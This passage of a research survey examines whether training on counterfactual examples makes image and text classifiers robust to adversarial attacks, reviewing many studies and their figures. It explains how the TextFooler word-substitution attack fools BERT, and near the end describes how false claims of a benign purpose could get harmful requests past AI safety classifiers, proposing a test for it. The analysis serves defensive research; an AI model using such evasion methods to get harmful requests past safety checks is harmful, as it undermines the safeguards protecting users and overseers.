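Another approach is to generate counterfactual images and train on them. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023) does this with photographs of more than 5,800 apples, some damaged by worms. A generator changes an image as little as possible to make a healthy apple look damaged or a damaged apple look healthy. The classifier sorts images into "undamaged", "damaged" and "fake", and it trains on the generator's images, which are labelled "fake".

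The classifier therefore learns to tell real images from generated ones, much as a JEM does, rather than to keep the old label or accept the new one. As the classifier improves, the generator has to make subtler and more realistic changes to fool it.

Here "robust" does mean resistant to attack. Under 10-step PGD attacks of increasing strength, Bischof and colleagues' classifier kept a higher F1 score than the same network trained conventionally. The generator's branch for classifying apples, which learned only from real images, was no more robust than its conventional counterpart. This is weak evidence that training on the counterfactuals made the difference.

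The test was mild. Bischof and colleagues showed the scores only as curves, compared them only with undefended networks, and did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. The "fake" output doesn't help against PGD. An attacker who aims for "undamaged" also lowers the probability of "fake", because the probabilities add up to one. Bischof and colleagues call this output a dependable measure of the classifier's uncertainty, but its correlation with the classifier's loss was only about 0.1.

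They also report no significant drop in accuracy. This is true of their best classifier, which scored 97.9% on unaltered images, compared with 98.0% after conventional training, but with a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 83.6%.

Woods and colleagues also measured resistance to attack, but most of their improvement came from other methods. They combined adversarial training with a penalty on the length of the input gradient. They scored each network by plotting its accuracy against the size of the attack and measuring the area under the curve that lies above chance accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this area was 0.0107 with adversarial training alone and 0.0197 with the penalty added, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.4% to 68.4%. The network trained with both methods was more accurate than the other only once the L2 change reached about 0.55, slightly above the usual limit of 0.5.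 They tested only a gradient-based attack.

In a separate experiment, they showed people attacked images and asked whether each still belonged to its original class. They then retrained the network with the images marked "unchanged", keeping their original labels, and discarded those that had become label-changing counterfactuals. This is adversarial training with a human check on the true label. Adding 448 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 made no difference, and adding 1,331 raised the area by about 3%.

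The effect was larger on chest X-rays, where Woods and colleagues added 46 images to a training set of 199 and the area rose from 0.00057 to 0.00095. When they chose the 46 images without using the human answers, the area instead fell to 0.00049, perhaps because some of those images no longer matched their labels. The test set had only 48 images, so this result is suggestive at best. The human check is also imperfect, since on CIFAR-10 two people gave the same answer for only 68% of the images they both judged.

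### Generated counterfactuals on shifted data

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use "counterfactual" in the causal sense. Their generator produces an object's shape, its texture and the background separately, and can take each from a different class. One image combines the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. A classifier trained to name the shape in such images should learn to ignore texture and background.

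The paper begins by noting that neural networks can fail on images altered by an adversary and on familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Its main experiments address only the second problem. In one, the colour of each handwritten digit matched its label during training but was random in the test. Training on counterfactuals raised test accuracy from 35.9% to 95.1%. This is an impressive gain, but the designers knew in advance which feature was misleading.

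The results on ordinary photographs were more modest. In a nine-class version of ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger measured accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. Counterfactual training narrowed the gap between the two from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of the narrowing came from a 2.8-point fall in accuracy with matching backgrounds, while accuracy with random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points.

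Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used the same kind of test. They erased the object from a photograph, filled the hole to match the background, and trained the classifier to give the original class a low probability, so that a photograph of a bird was in effect relabelled "not a bird". They also made "factual" images, which keep the object and its label but change the background.

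With backgrounds from random classes, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.3% with the best counterfactual images, to 57.1% with the best factual ones, and to 58.2% with both. Accuracy also depended a good deal on how the hole was filled, falling to 46.5% when it was tiled with a piece of the background.

Chang and colleagues used FGSM only to make another kind of factual image, by attacking the background and leaving the object alone. They did not use it to test resistance to attack. Training on those images gave 51.6% accuracy with random backgrounds, almost the same as no augmentation, and they report that PGD performed similarly. So training against small adversarial changes to a background did not teach the classifier to cope with a different background. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, so better accuracy on shifted images is not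 a reliable sign of resistance to attack.

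## Evidence from text classifiers

Any edit to a text replaces, adds or removes something a reader can see, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly in the way they can shift a pixel by three per cent of its range. For text classifiers, counterfactuals and attacks therefore differ mainly in whether the edit changes the text's meaning.

One film review in Kaushik and colleagues' data says that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic". An editor changed this to "is supposed to be fantastic", which turns the praise into a complaint and changes the review's true label from positive to negative. A word-substitution attack might instead replace "fantastic" with "marvellous" to try to make the classifier label the review negative, even though any reader would still call it positive.

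### How a word-substitution attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. To rank the words by importance, TextFooler deletes each one in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate network. If one of the remaining substitutes changes the prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

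A valid attack x′ on a text x must meet two conditions:

$$F(x')\neq F(x),\qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x',x)\ge\kappa$$

Here F is the classifier, Sim is the similarity measure and κ is the lowest similarity allowed. Attacks on text must therefore meet a minimum similarity instead of staying within a maximum distance. On film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model and a leading text classifier at the time, from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed about 6% of the words and queried the classifier about 1,100 times per review.

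Neither condition refers to the true label. Similarity is used as a proxy for it, but an automatic measure may rate "fantastic" and "supposed to be fantastic" as similar even though they can call for different labels. Jin and colleagues therefore asked people to label a sample of the altered texts, and report that people still classified them correctly. The definition has hardly changed since. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which uses language models to write attacks on other language models, counts a sentence as adversarial if it keeps the original meaning but receives the wrong label.

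TextFooler exploits classifiers that react to changes they should ignore. Joshi and He point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-changing counterfactuals mainly correct the opposite fault, by training a classifier to react to changes it has been ignoring.

Training with counterfactuals could still help indirectly. In experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, linear classifiers trained on film reviews treated the word "script" as a sign of a bad review, so an attacker could make a negative review look better by writing "screenplay" instead. Editors had no reason to change "script", so adding the edited reviews to the training data broke the word's link with bad reviews. That should make this substitution useless.

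### Human edits and reviews from other sources

Kaushik and colleagues had two crowd workers edit each review, which took each worker about five minutes. The two workers' edits overlapped by only about a quarter, so more than one small edit can usually reverse a review's sentiment.

To separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data, the researchers compared two training sets of about 3,400 reviews each. One contained only ordinary reviews, and the other contained half as many, plus an edited version of each. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

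| Test data | Ordinary reviews only | Ordinary and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Some of the nine-point gain on edited reviews may come from learning the editors' habits, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. A separate BERT classifier could tell edited reviews from unedited ones 77% of the time. Learning these habits doesn't explain the gains on texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which nobody had edited. The mixed training set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of classifier and these three sources.

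All of these figures concern shifted data. Kaushik and colleagues did not attack any of the classifiers.

### The same amount of ordinary data

The results were worse for natural language inference, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one of the sentences until a different answer became correct. For example, where the premise said that students were in a lecture hall, a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field".

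Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used these edits to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. One training set held 8,300 sentence pairs, 1,700 of them originals and the rest edited versions. They compared it with 8,300 unedited pairs from the same source, SNLI, and with the 1,700 originals alone. They tested the classifiers on MNLI, which covers the same task with sentences from much more varied texts.

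Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that variety matters. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so the counterfactual training set had fewer distinct four-word sequences (42,500) than the ordinary one (60,200). If editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

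One of their tests is closer to an attack. It adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but introduces a negation, which classifiers often treat as a sign of contradiction. The classifier trained with edited pairs did worse on this test than the one trained on ordinary data, and even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals.

Joshi and He found the same weakness, with an accuracy of 49.6% after counterfactual training and 57.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. A likely cause, they found, is that the edits strengthened a misleading association between negation and the label "contradiction" instead of breaking it as intended. Among hypotheses that contained a negation, the share labelled "contradiction" was higher in the edited data than in the original data, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way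 to create a contradiction.

The added phrase is the same for every sentence and was not tuned to fool a particular classifier, so it is a much weaker attack than TextFooler. But it keeps the true label, and counterfactual training made the classifier more vulnerable to it.

### Edits that cover only some of what matters

Joshi and He's linear model, described earlier, predicts that a classifier will neglect reliable features that the editors leave alone. To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the edits to SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 ordinary pairs plus 700 edited versions that all used the same type of edit, then tested it on several types of edit. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

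| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations | Tested on changes of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with every other type in the table. A classifier trained on insertions such as "the tall man" lost 14 points on negations. Some of these averages varied by four or five points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the 14-point loss is much larger than that variation.

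The pattern was less severe in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on changes of quantity from 61.0% to 70.8%, although the training data contained no quantity edits. The training set was much larger, with 9,427 examples, and only 683 of them were edited. The unedited examples may have kept the classifier from forgetting other features.

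On MNLI, accuracy also rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit while holding the total at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits of the same types helped less, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results. The benefit depended on the pretrained model as well. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after counterfactual training and 59.7% after ordinary training, but the stronger RoBERTa scored 70.0% after counterfactual training and 73.8% after ordinary training. Better pretraining probably teaches a model many of the features that the edits were meant to highlight, so results from 2019 are a poor guide to what counterfactuals can add today.

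Features that the editors missed also remain open to attack, and few editors would think of most of the substitutes that TextFooler tries.

### Letting a language model write the edits

A language model could supply more varied edits if people's are too similar. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to make eight types of edit on request, including negation, insertion and changes of quantity. The model can change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Workers then label each new text. Between 40% and 63% of the edits left the true label unchanged, depending on the task, so a classifier trained on them learns both when to change its answer and when to keep it. Labelling a sentence pair took about 36 seconds, compared with about two minutes for writing an edit by hand.

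Wu and colleagues compared adding counterfactuals to the training data with adding the same number of ordinary examples. For sentiment, they trained one classifier on 4,000 ordinary texts plus 2,000 counterfactuals and the other on 6,000 ordinary texts. The counterfactuals raised accuracy from 86.5% to 89.7% on the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, and by 1.6 to 1.8 points on two collections of Twitter posts. Accuracy didn't change much on ordinary reviews from IMDb or Yelp. For natural language inference, the largest gain was on DNC, a difficult test set, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7%, but accuracy on a set of stress tests stayed at 65.1%.

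These gains are fairly small, and some depended on choosing the edits carefully. In a pilot study by Wu and colleagues, randomly chosen counterfactuals seemed no better than additional ordinary data for inference and for detecting duplicate questions. They then directed the edits at particular patterns, such as prepositions, but did not test the retrained classifiers against adversarial attacks.

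*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the human work further. People labelled 100 of Polyjuice's edits, and a second classifier learned from these how an edit affects the label. It then labelled 900 more, chosen partly because the classifier was unsure about them. Each edited text could keep its original label or receive the opposite one.

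For sentiment, the error rate on new counterfactuals fell from 17–21%, depending on the type of edit, to about 2%. When the researchers left one type of edit out of all the training, the error rate on that type was 5–13%. This fits Joshi and He's finding about coverage, although here the classifier also improved on unfamiliar edits. The method also lowered the error rate on Amazon reviews from 20.0% to 12.9% and on Yelp reviews from 15.7% to 10.4%.

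Balashankar and colleagues call the first result an improvement in robustness, but they define robustness as accuracy on a test set of counterfactuals and treat adversarial robustness as outside their scope. They compared several ways of labelling the same number of counterfactuals, but did not compare the counterfactuals with 1,000 extra ordinary sentences, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having more data.

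One labelling method in the comparison gave every edited text its original label, except for negations, which received the opposite label. This raised the error rate on all six outside datasets relative to using no counterfactuals, for example from 20.0% to 21.5% on Amazon reviews. Keeping the original label, as adversarial training does, is therefore harmful when edits can change the meaning.

Edits larger than the minimum can also help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite more of each review while keeping some similarity to the original. Training on these looser versions improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. Greater variety may therefore help more than a clean contrast between two nearly identical texts.

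On shifted data, the evidence favours counterfactuals for sentiment classification when the edits are varied. With equal amounts of data, the gains are usually about two to five points. For natural language inference, human edits have often been no better than ordinary examples and sometimes worse.

### A method tested under attack

Counterfactual Adversarial Training (CAT) is unusual among the methods that claim a gain in robustness because its developers, Luu and Inoue (2023), tested it against word substitutions. To create training examples, they picked the roughly 1,200 training texts on which a RoBERTa classifier was least confident. A second language model then replaced the most important words one at a time until the classifier's prediction changed. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have the same positive, negative or neutral tone. Luu and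 Inoue call the results counterfactual explanations, but they trained on them with the original labels, which makes CAT a form of adversarial training. In their illustration, "Spielberg's movie is always exciting" becomes "Cameron's movie is always exciting", and the classifier has to learn that both are positive.

To test it, they used the same substitution method on new texts. The table gives the results in per cent.

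| Task and classifier | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy on altered texts | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, original | 90.4 | 9.7 | 98.0 |
| Inference, with CAT | 90.2 | 15.1 | 89.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets, original | 74.4 | 23.0 | 96.5 |
| Sentiment of tweets, with CAT | 75.6 | 41.9 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on the altered texts is higher than the usual robust accuracy, which counts only texts classified correctly both before and after the attack. The attack changed 98% of the original inference classifier's predictions, so its robust accuracy is at most 2%. If both figures come from the same altered texts, most of the 9.7% classified correctly after the attack must have been misclassified before it. By the same reasoning, CAT's robust accuracy is at most about 10% for inference and 40% for tweets. The improvement for tweets is still large, but the inference classifier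 remains very easy to fool.

Incorrect labels may explain part of this difference. Changing "eating" to "drinking" keeps the part of speech and the tone, so it could pass both checks, but in natural language inference it can turn entailment into contradiction. Keeping the old label would then train the classifier on an error. In sentiment analysis, a change that keeps the tone is much more likely to leave the label correct.

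The test also favours CAT because it uses the same kind of attack as the training. Luu and Inoue don't say whether they searched for new substitutions against the retrained classifiers or reused those that had fooled the original ones. If they reused them, an attacker who started a fresh search would probably do better. They did not run TextFooler, and did not compare CAT with ordinary adversarial training or with further training on 1,200 more real texts. The evidence supports adversarial training on word substitutions more than training on counterfactuals.

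### Newer language models and safety classifiers

Larger language models have made counterfactuals easier to produce, but researchers still usually measure robustness by accuracy on edited test data. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text to change a BERT classifier's prediction to a chosen label. If the edit fails, the model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a list of the most influential words, and tries again. On news articles, the best version changed the prediction 97.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues report that training on the edited texts improves robustness, which they measure as accuracy on counterfactuals written by people.

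This procedure is very similar to TextFooler. Both query the classifier, focus on influential words and stop when the prediction changes. The language model is instructed to write a text that fits the new label, but the stopping rule depends only on the classifier's prediction. The procedure would therefore accept a text that fools the classifier, even though the new label would be wrong for that text.

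*SALAD* (2025) combines counterfactuals written by a language model with a contrastive loss, which moves some pairs of texts closer together in the classifier's internal representation and others further apart. It criticises most earlier work with language models for generating data without developing training methods that make classifiers more robust. Few studies have directly tested such counterfactuals against word-substitution attacks, although the software for doing so is readily available. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates a different kind of defence with three established attacks: TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which also alters characters. To test counterfactuals directly, a researcher could run the same attacks on two classifiers, one trained with counterfactuals and the other with an equal number of ordinary texts.

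The question matters for safety classifiers, which decide whether a message to an AI system is harmful. They can wrongly block harmless messages that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless messages should make them rely less on those words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes earlier work that uses minimally edited pairs for this purpose, but takes its own harmless examples from realistic educational, journalistic, defensive and clinical requests. The stated reason is that these resemble messages the classifier will receive.

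An attacker, by contrast, tries to make a harmful request look harmless while keeping its harmful content. Training on realistic harmless examples could make this easier if the classifier learns to treat a stated purpose as evidence that a request is harmless. Someone could then falsely claim to be a teacher or a nurse, much as the loan applicant falsely claimed to have two pets. Preventing this would require training data that includes harmful requests with the same claims, still labelled harmful. Researchers could test for this weakness by adding such false claims to harmful requests and measuring how many the classifier lets through.

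## The view that robustness and counterfactuals conflict

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its prediction when an input changes slightly, but a label-changing counterfactual requires a different prediction. If the counterfactual's change fits within the perturbation budget, the classifier can't do both. Some researchers think this conflict explains part of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose. Others have found that robust training makes it harder for people to reverse a classifier's decision about them.

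### Overlapping balls

Suppose a picture x has the label A, and a counterfactual x′ at distance d from it has a different label, B. By the usual measure of robust accuracy, a classifier is right about a picture only if it gives that picture's label to every point within distance ε of it. The point halfway between x and x′ is d/2 from each. Once ε exceeds d/2, a classifier would have to give that point both labels to be right about both pictures, which is impossible.

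With d = 1, a budget of 0.4 causes no problem, because the two balls don't touch. With a budget of 0.6, the classifier would have to answer both A and B for every point between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way from x to x′. The argument holds for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

This assumes that both pictures are in the data. If only x is there, and x′ is the nearest input with a different true label, the conflict starts only when ε reaches 1. Adversarial training then teaches the classifier to label x′ as A, which is wrong. Adding x′ to the data lowers the limit to 0.5.

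Minimal edits leave even less room for robustness. In the loan data, people with above-average salaries repay, and an editor changed the form (1, 0.2, 0) to (−1, 0.2, 0). The two forms are 2 apart and the true boundary is halfway between them, so a classifier that uses this boundary can be robust around both with any budget up to 1. If the editor had lowered the salary only to −0.1, the forms would be 1.1 apart. A classifier could still be robust around both with a budget of 0.55, but only by putting its boundary at a salary of 0.45 and refusing some applicants who would repay. A classifier that avoids such mistakes can be robust around both forms only if the budget is below 0.1. Kaushik and colleagues asked their editors to make no unnecessary changes, which tends to produce counterfactuals this close to the boundary.

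### Generated counterfactuals and robust classifiers

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, looked for this conflict in real classifiers. They needed counterfactuals that didn't depend on the classifiers under test, so they used a diffusion model that can generate images of a chosen class. At each of the model's 1,000 steps, they added a pull back towards the original image x, so that the result is in effect a sample from

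$$p(x'\mid x,y')\;\propto\;p(x'\mid y')\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x'-x\|_1\Big)$$

The first factor is high for realistic images of the new class y′, and the second is high for images close to x. They set σ to 0.2 and also exaggerated the influence of the class. The L1 distance favours changing only a few pixels.

They took 10,000 training images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. From each image they made two new ones for each of the ten classes, including its own, which gave 200,000 images per dataset. They then trained classifiers with L2 adversarial training at several perturbation budgets.

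As the budget grew, the classifiers lost confidence on unaltered training images that had close counterfactuals and became more likely to misclassify them. The distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variance in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. The robust classifiers did very badly on counterfactuals of other classes and tended to give these the original image's label.

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 93.1% with ordinary training to 84.9% with a training budget of 0.5 and 58.4% with a budget of 2. The classifier trained at 2 was also less accurate against small attacks, scoring 47.5% against PGD with a budget of 0.5, compared with 54.7% for the classifier trained at 0.5.

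On SVHN, training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 and above. Many of the SVHN counterfactuals lie about 1 away from their originals, so balls of radius 0.5 around each begin to overlap. Yeats and colleagues suggest that this overlap may be connected to the collapse. However, the counterfactuals were not in the training data, and a ball of radius 0.5 around an original reaches only halfway to them. Other researchers have trained successfully on SVHN with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.7. The collapse may therefore have had more to do with the training settings.

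The correlation with distance is better evidence, but it depends on whether the generated images belong to their new classes. Yeats and colleagues checked this with ordinary classifiers, which usually gave the intended label, but did not ask people to label the images. The ordinary classifiers may have responded to faint patterns that the diffusion model reproduced. If some of the images still look like the old class to a person, the robust classifiers were right to keep the old label for them. On SVHN, the ordinary classifiers agreed with the intended labels less often, and Yeats and colleagues saw the method fail in some cases.

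They also note that they tested one type of classifier, one type of diffusion model, one attack and one norm, on two datasets.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

A counterfactual that changes the label but not the classifier's prediction is an invariance-based adversarial example, the bottom-left cell of the earlier table. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that ordinary networks make this kind of mistake too. They built an image classifier that can run backwards without losing information. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the decision. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores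 as the first.

They blame the usual classification loss. Once a few features predict the label well, the loss does little to make the network use any others. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This forces the information about the label into the scores.

The changes in that experiment could be of any size. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that resistance to small changes can make the problem worse. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same label, so no attack can change its prediction. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small changes then have no effect, but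 pictures that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 can become identical before the network processes them.

Another of their examples resembles the unused field on the loan form. A classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and it ignores ten of the dimensions. It is almost perfect on ordinary test data. But an attacker can take a point on the inner sphere whose ten ignored coordinates are zero and move it to the outer sphere by changing only those coordinates. The point moves √(1.3² − 1²), or about 0.83, and the prediction stays the same.

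*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest test, on MNIST digits. For each of 100 digits, the attack rotated and shifted training images of other classes to find the closest match, then changed the digit towards that match as far as the limit on perturbation size allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

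With an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic changes and 26% of the changes made by hand succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. An attack that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded 55% of the time, and its successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

The researchers then compared the classifiers' predictions with the new human labels. On the successful changes at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at the same budget never agreed with them. Both networks classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. There were only dozens of successful changes, but robust classifiers did worse than the undefended one against every version of the attack. Agreement also fell steadily as the training budget grew.

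They also tested a defence that is mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test digits under any change within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed digits, this classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but it applies even when a change to the digit has made the original label wrong.

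Tramèr and colleagues attribute the fact that so much invariance does not hurt accuracy on ordinary digits to features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't change that number much. A classifier that relies on such a feature does well on test digits and resists attacks, but it can miss a change that turns one digit into another.

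A better measure of distance could in principle remove the conflict, if it placed every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### Whether the balls overlap in practice

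The usual reply is that real budgets are too small for the balls to overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. In CIFAR-10 it is 0.212, while twice the usual budget of 0.031 is 0.062. In MNIST it is 0.737, while twice a budget of 0.1 is 0.2. In SVHN it is 0.094 once three duplicate or very noisy images are removed.

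If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to attacks of size up to r by choosing the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attack of size r leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which they found generalise poorly from training images to test images.

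The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues show a gap in this argument. A budget of 0.3 is less than half of 0.737, so the balls around the training digits don't overlap. Yet people saw a different digit after some changes of 0.3. The nearest image in a dataset can be much further away than the nearest label-changing counterfactual, because datasets rarely contain minimal edits. Yang and colleagues' measurement shows that a classifier can score well on the dataset, but not that the old label stays correct throughout each ball.

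Poor generalisation can't fully explain the loss of accuracy either, since Yeats and colleagues found that robust classifiers misclassified some of their own training images. A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

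Even attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 change the true label of some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, then a record. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. They judged 727 invalid, either because the original object was no longer recognisable or because the image clearly showed something else.

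Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the full set correctly, which is close to the ceiling they predict as networks and datasets grow. The team was small and judged images from its own experiment. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the conflict affects about 7% of test images at this budget, while the network fails on 26%, so most of its failures would be real mistakes that better training could correct without any conflict.

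### Training against both kinds of error

Training on label-changing counterfactuals alongside adversarial examples might correct excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, which makes accidental features of neatly centred digits less useful to a classifier. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

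Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct combination in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They wanted robustness on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 16/255, where some but not all changes alter what people see. Ordinary adversarial training handles this badly because it still labels an image a frog after the changes have made it look partly like a deer. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

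In the later part of training, their method alternates between two kinds of example. For one kind, the attack has to keep the changed image perceptually similar to the original, and the network learns to keep its prediction. For the other, the attack changes the image without that restriction. Attacks on robust networks tend to add visible features of another class, so these images serve as approximate label-changing counterfactuals. Their training target is a mixture:

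$$\alpha\,f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here f gives the network's probabilities, x is the original image and δ̂ is a change at least as large as the full budget. The network learns to shift its prediction partway towards the new class. Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at 8/255 and 16/255, which suggests that relaxing the old label can help against ordinary attacks as well. But the new labels come from the network, so training could reinforce its mistakes. The evaluation also did not test whether the network correctly classifies images whose true label has changed.

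*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) directly tested text classifiers for both kinds of error. It attacked them with synonyms, which should leave the true label unchanged, and with single antonyms, which should change it. One antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in a question about analogue and digital systems, and the classifier still called the new question a duplicate of the original.

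Their method, BAT, trains the classifier with a loss that moves its internal representation of a sentence closer to that of the synonym version and further from that of the antonym version. The table compares BAT with ordinary training and two defences against synonym attacks: A2T, a form of adversarial training, and SAFER, which trains on random synonym substitutions. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded in natural language inference, so lower is better.

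| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| BAT, better version for antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made the classifiers more vulnerable to antonyms, as the conflict view predicts. A2T gave a good deal of protection against synonyms and barely changed the classifiers' vulnerability to antonyms, so a milder defence may avoid the conflict.

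BAT, which trains on both kinds of edit, greatly reduced antonym errors and left accuracy on unaltered text about the same. But it protected against synonym substitutions less well than defences aimed only at them, such as A2T, and for RoBERTa it was only about three points better than ordinary training. The antonym result somewhat overstates the benefit, because training and testing used the same kind of substitution, and an antonym doesn't always change the true label. Comparing SAFER trained with and without the antonym examples would show more clearly whether a strong defence can learn to respond to changes of meaning without becoming weaker.

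### The cost to people who seek recourse

A refused loan applicant needs a model counterfactual, and adversarial training moves model counterfactuals further away. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured this effect on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with adversarial budgets from 0 to 0.3 and searched for recourse with several methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and C-CHVAE. The average L2 change needed for recourse was always larger for the robust classifiers and generally grew with the budget.

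The searches also failed more often. For training budgets above 0.2, the share of searches that reached a favourable decision fell to about zero on average. Krishna and colleagues limited the resources of each search, so the searches may have missed some favourable inputs. A classifier that refused everyone would also make every search fail, and very large budgets can push a classifier towards refusing everyone.

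Their theorems add less than the experiments. For a linear classifier, they prove an upper limit on

$$\|\delta_{\text{ordinary}}\|-\|\delta_{\text{robust}}\|$$

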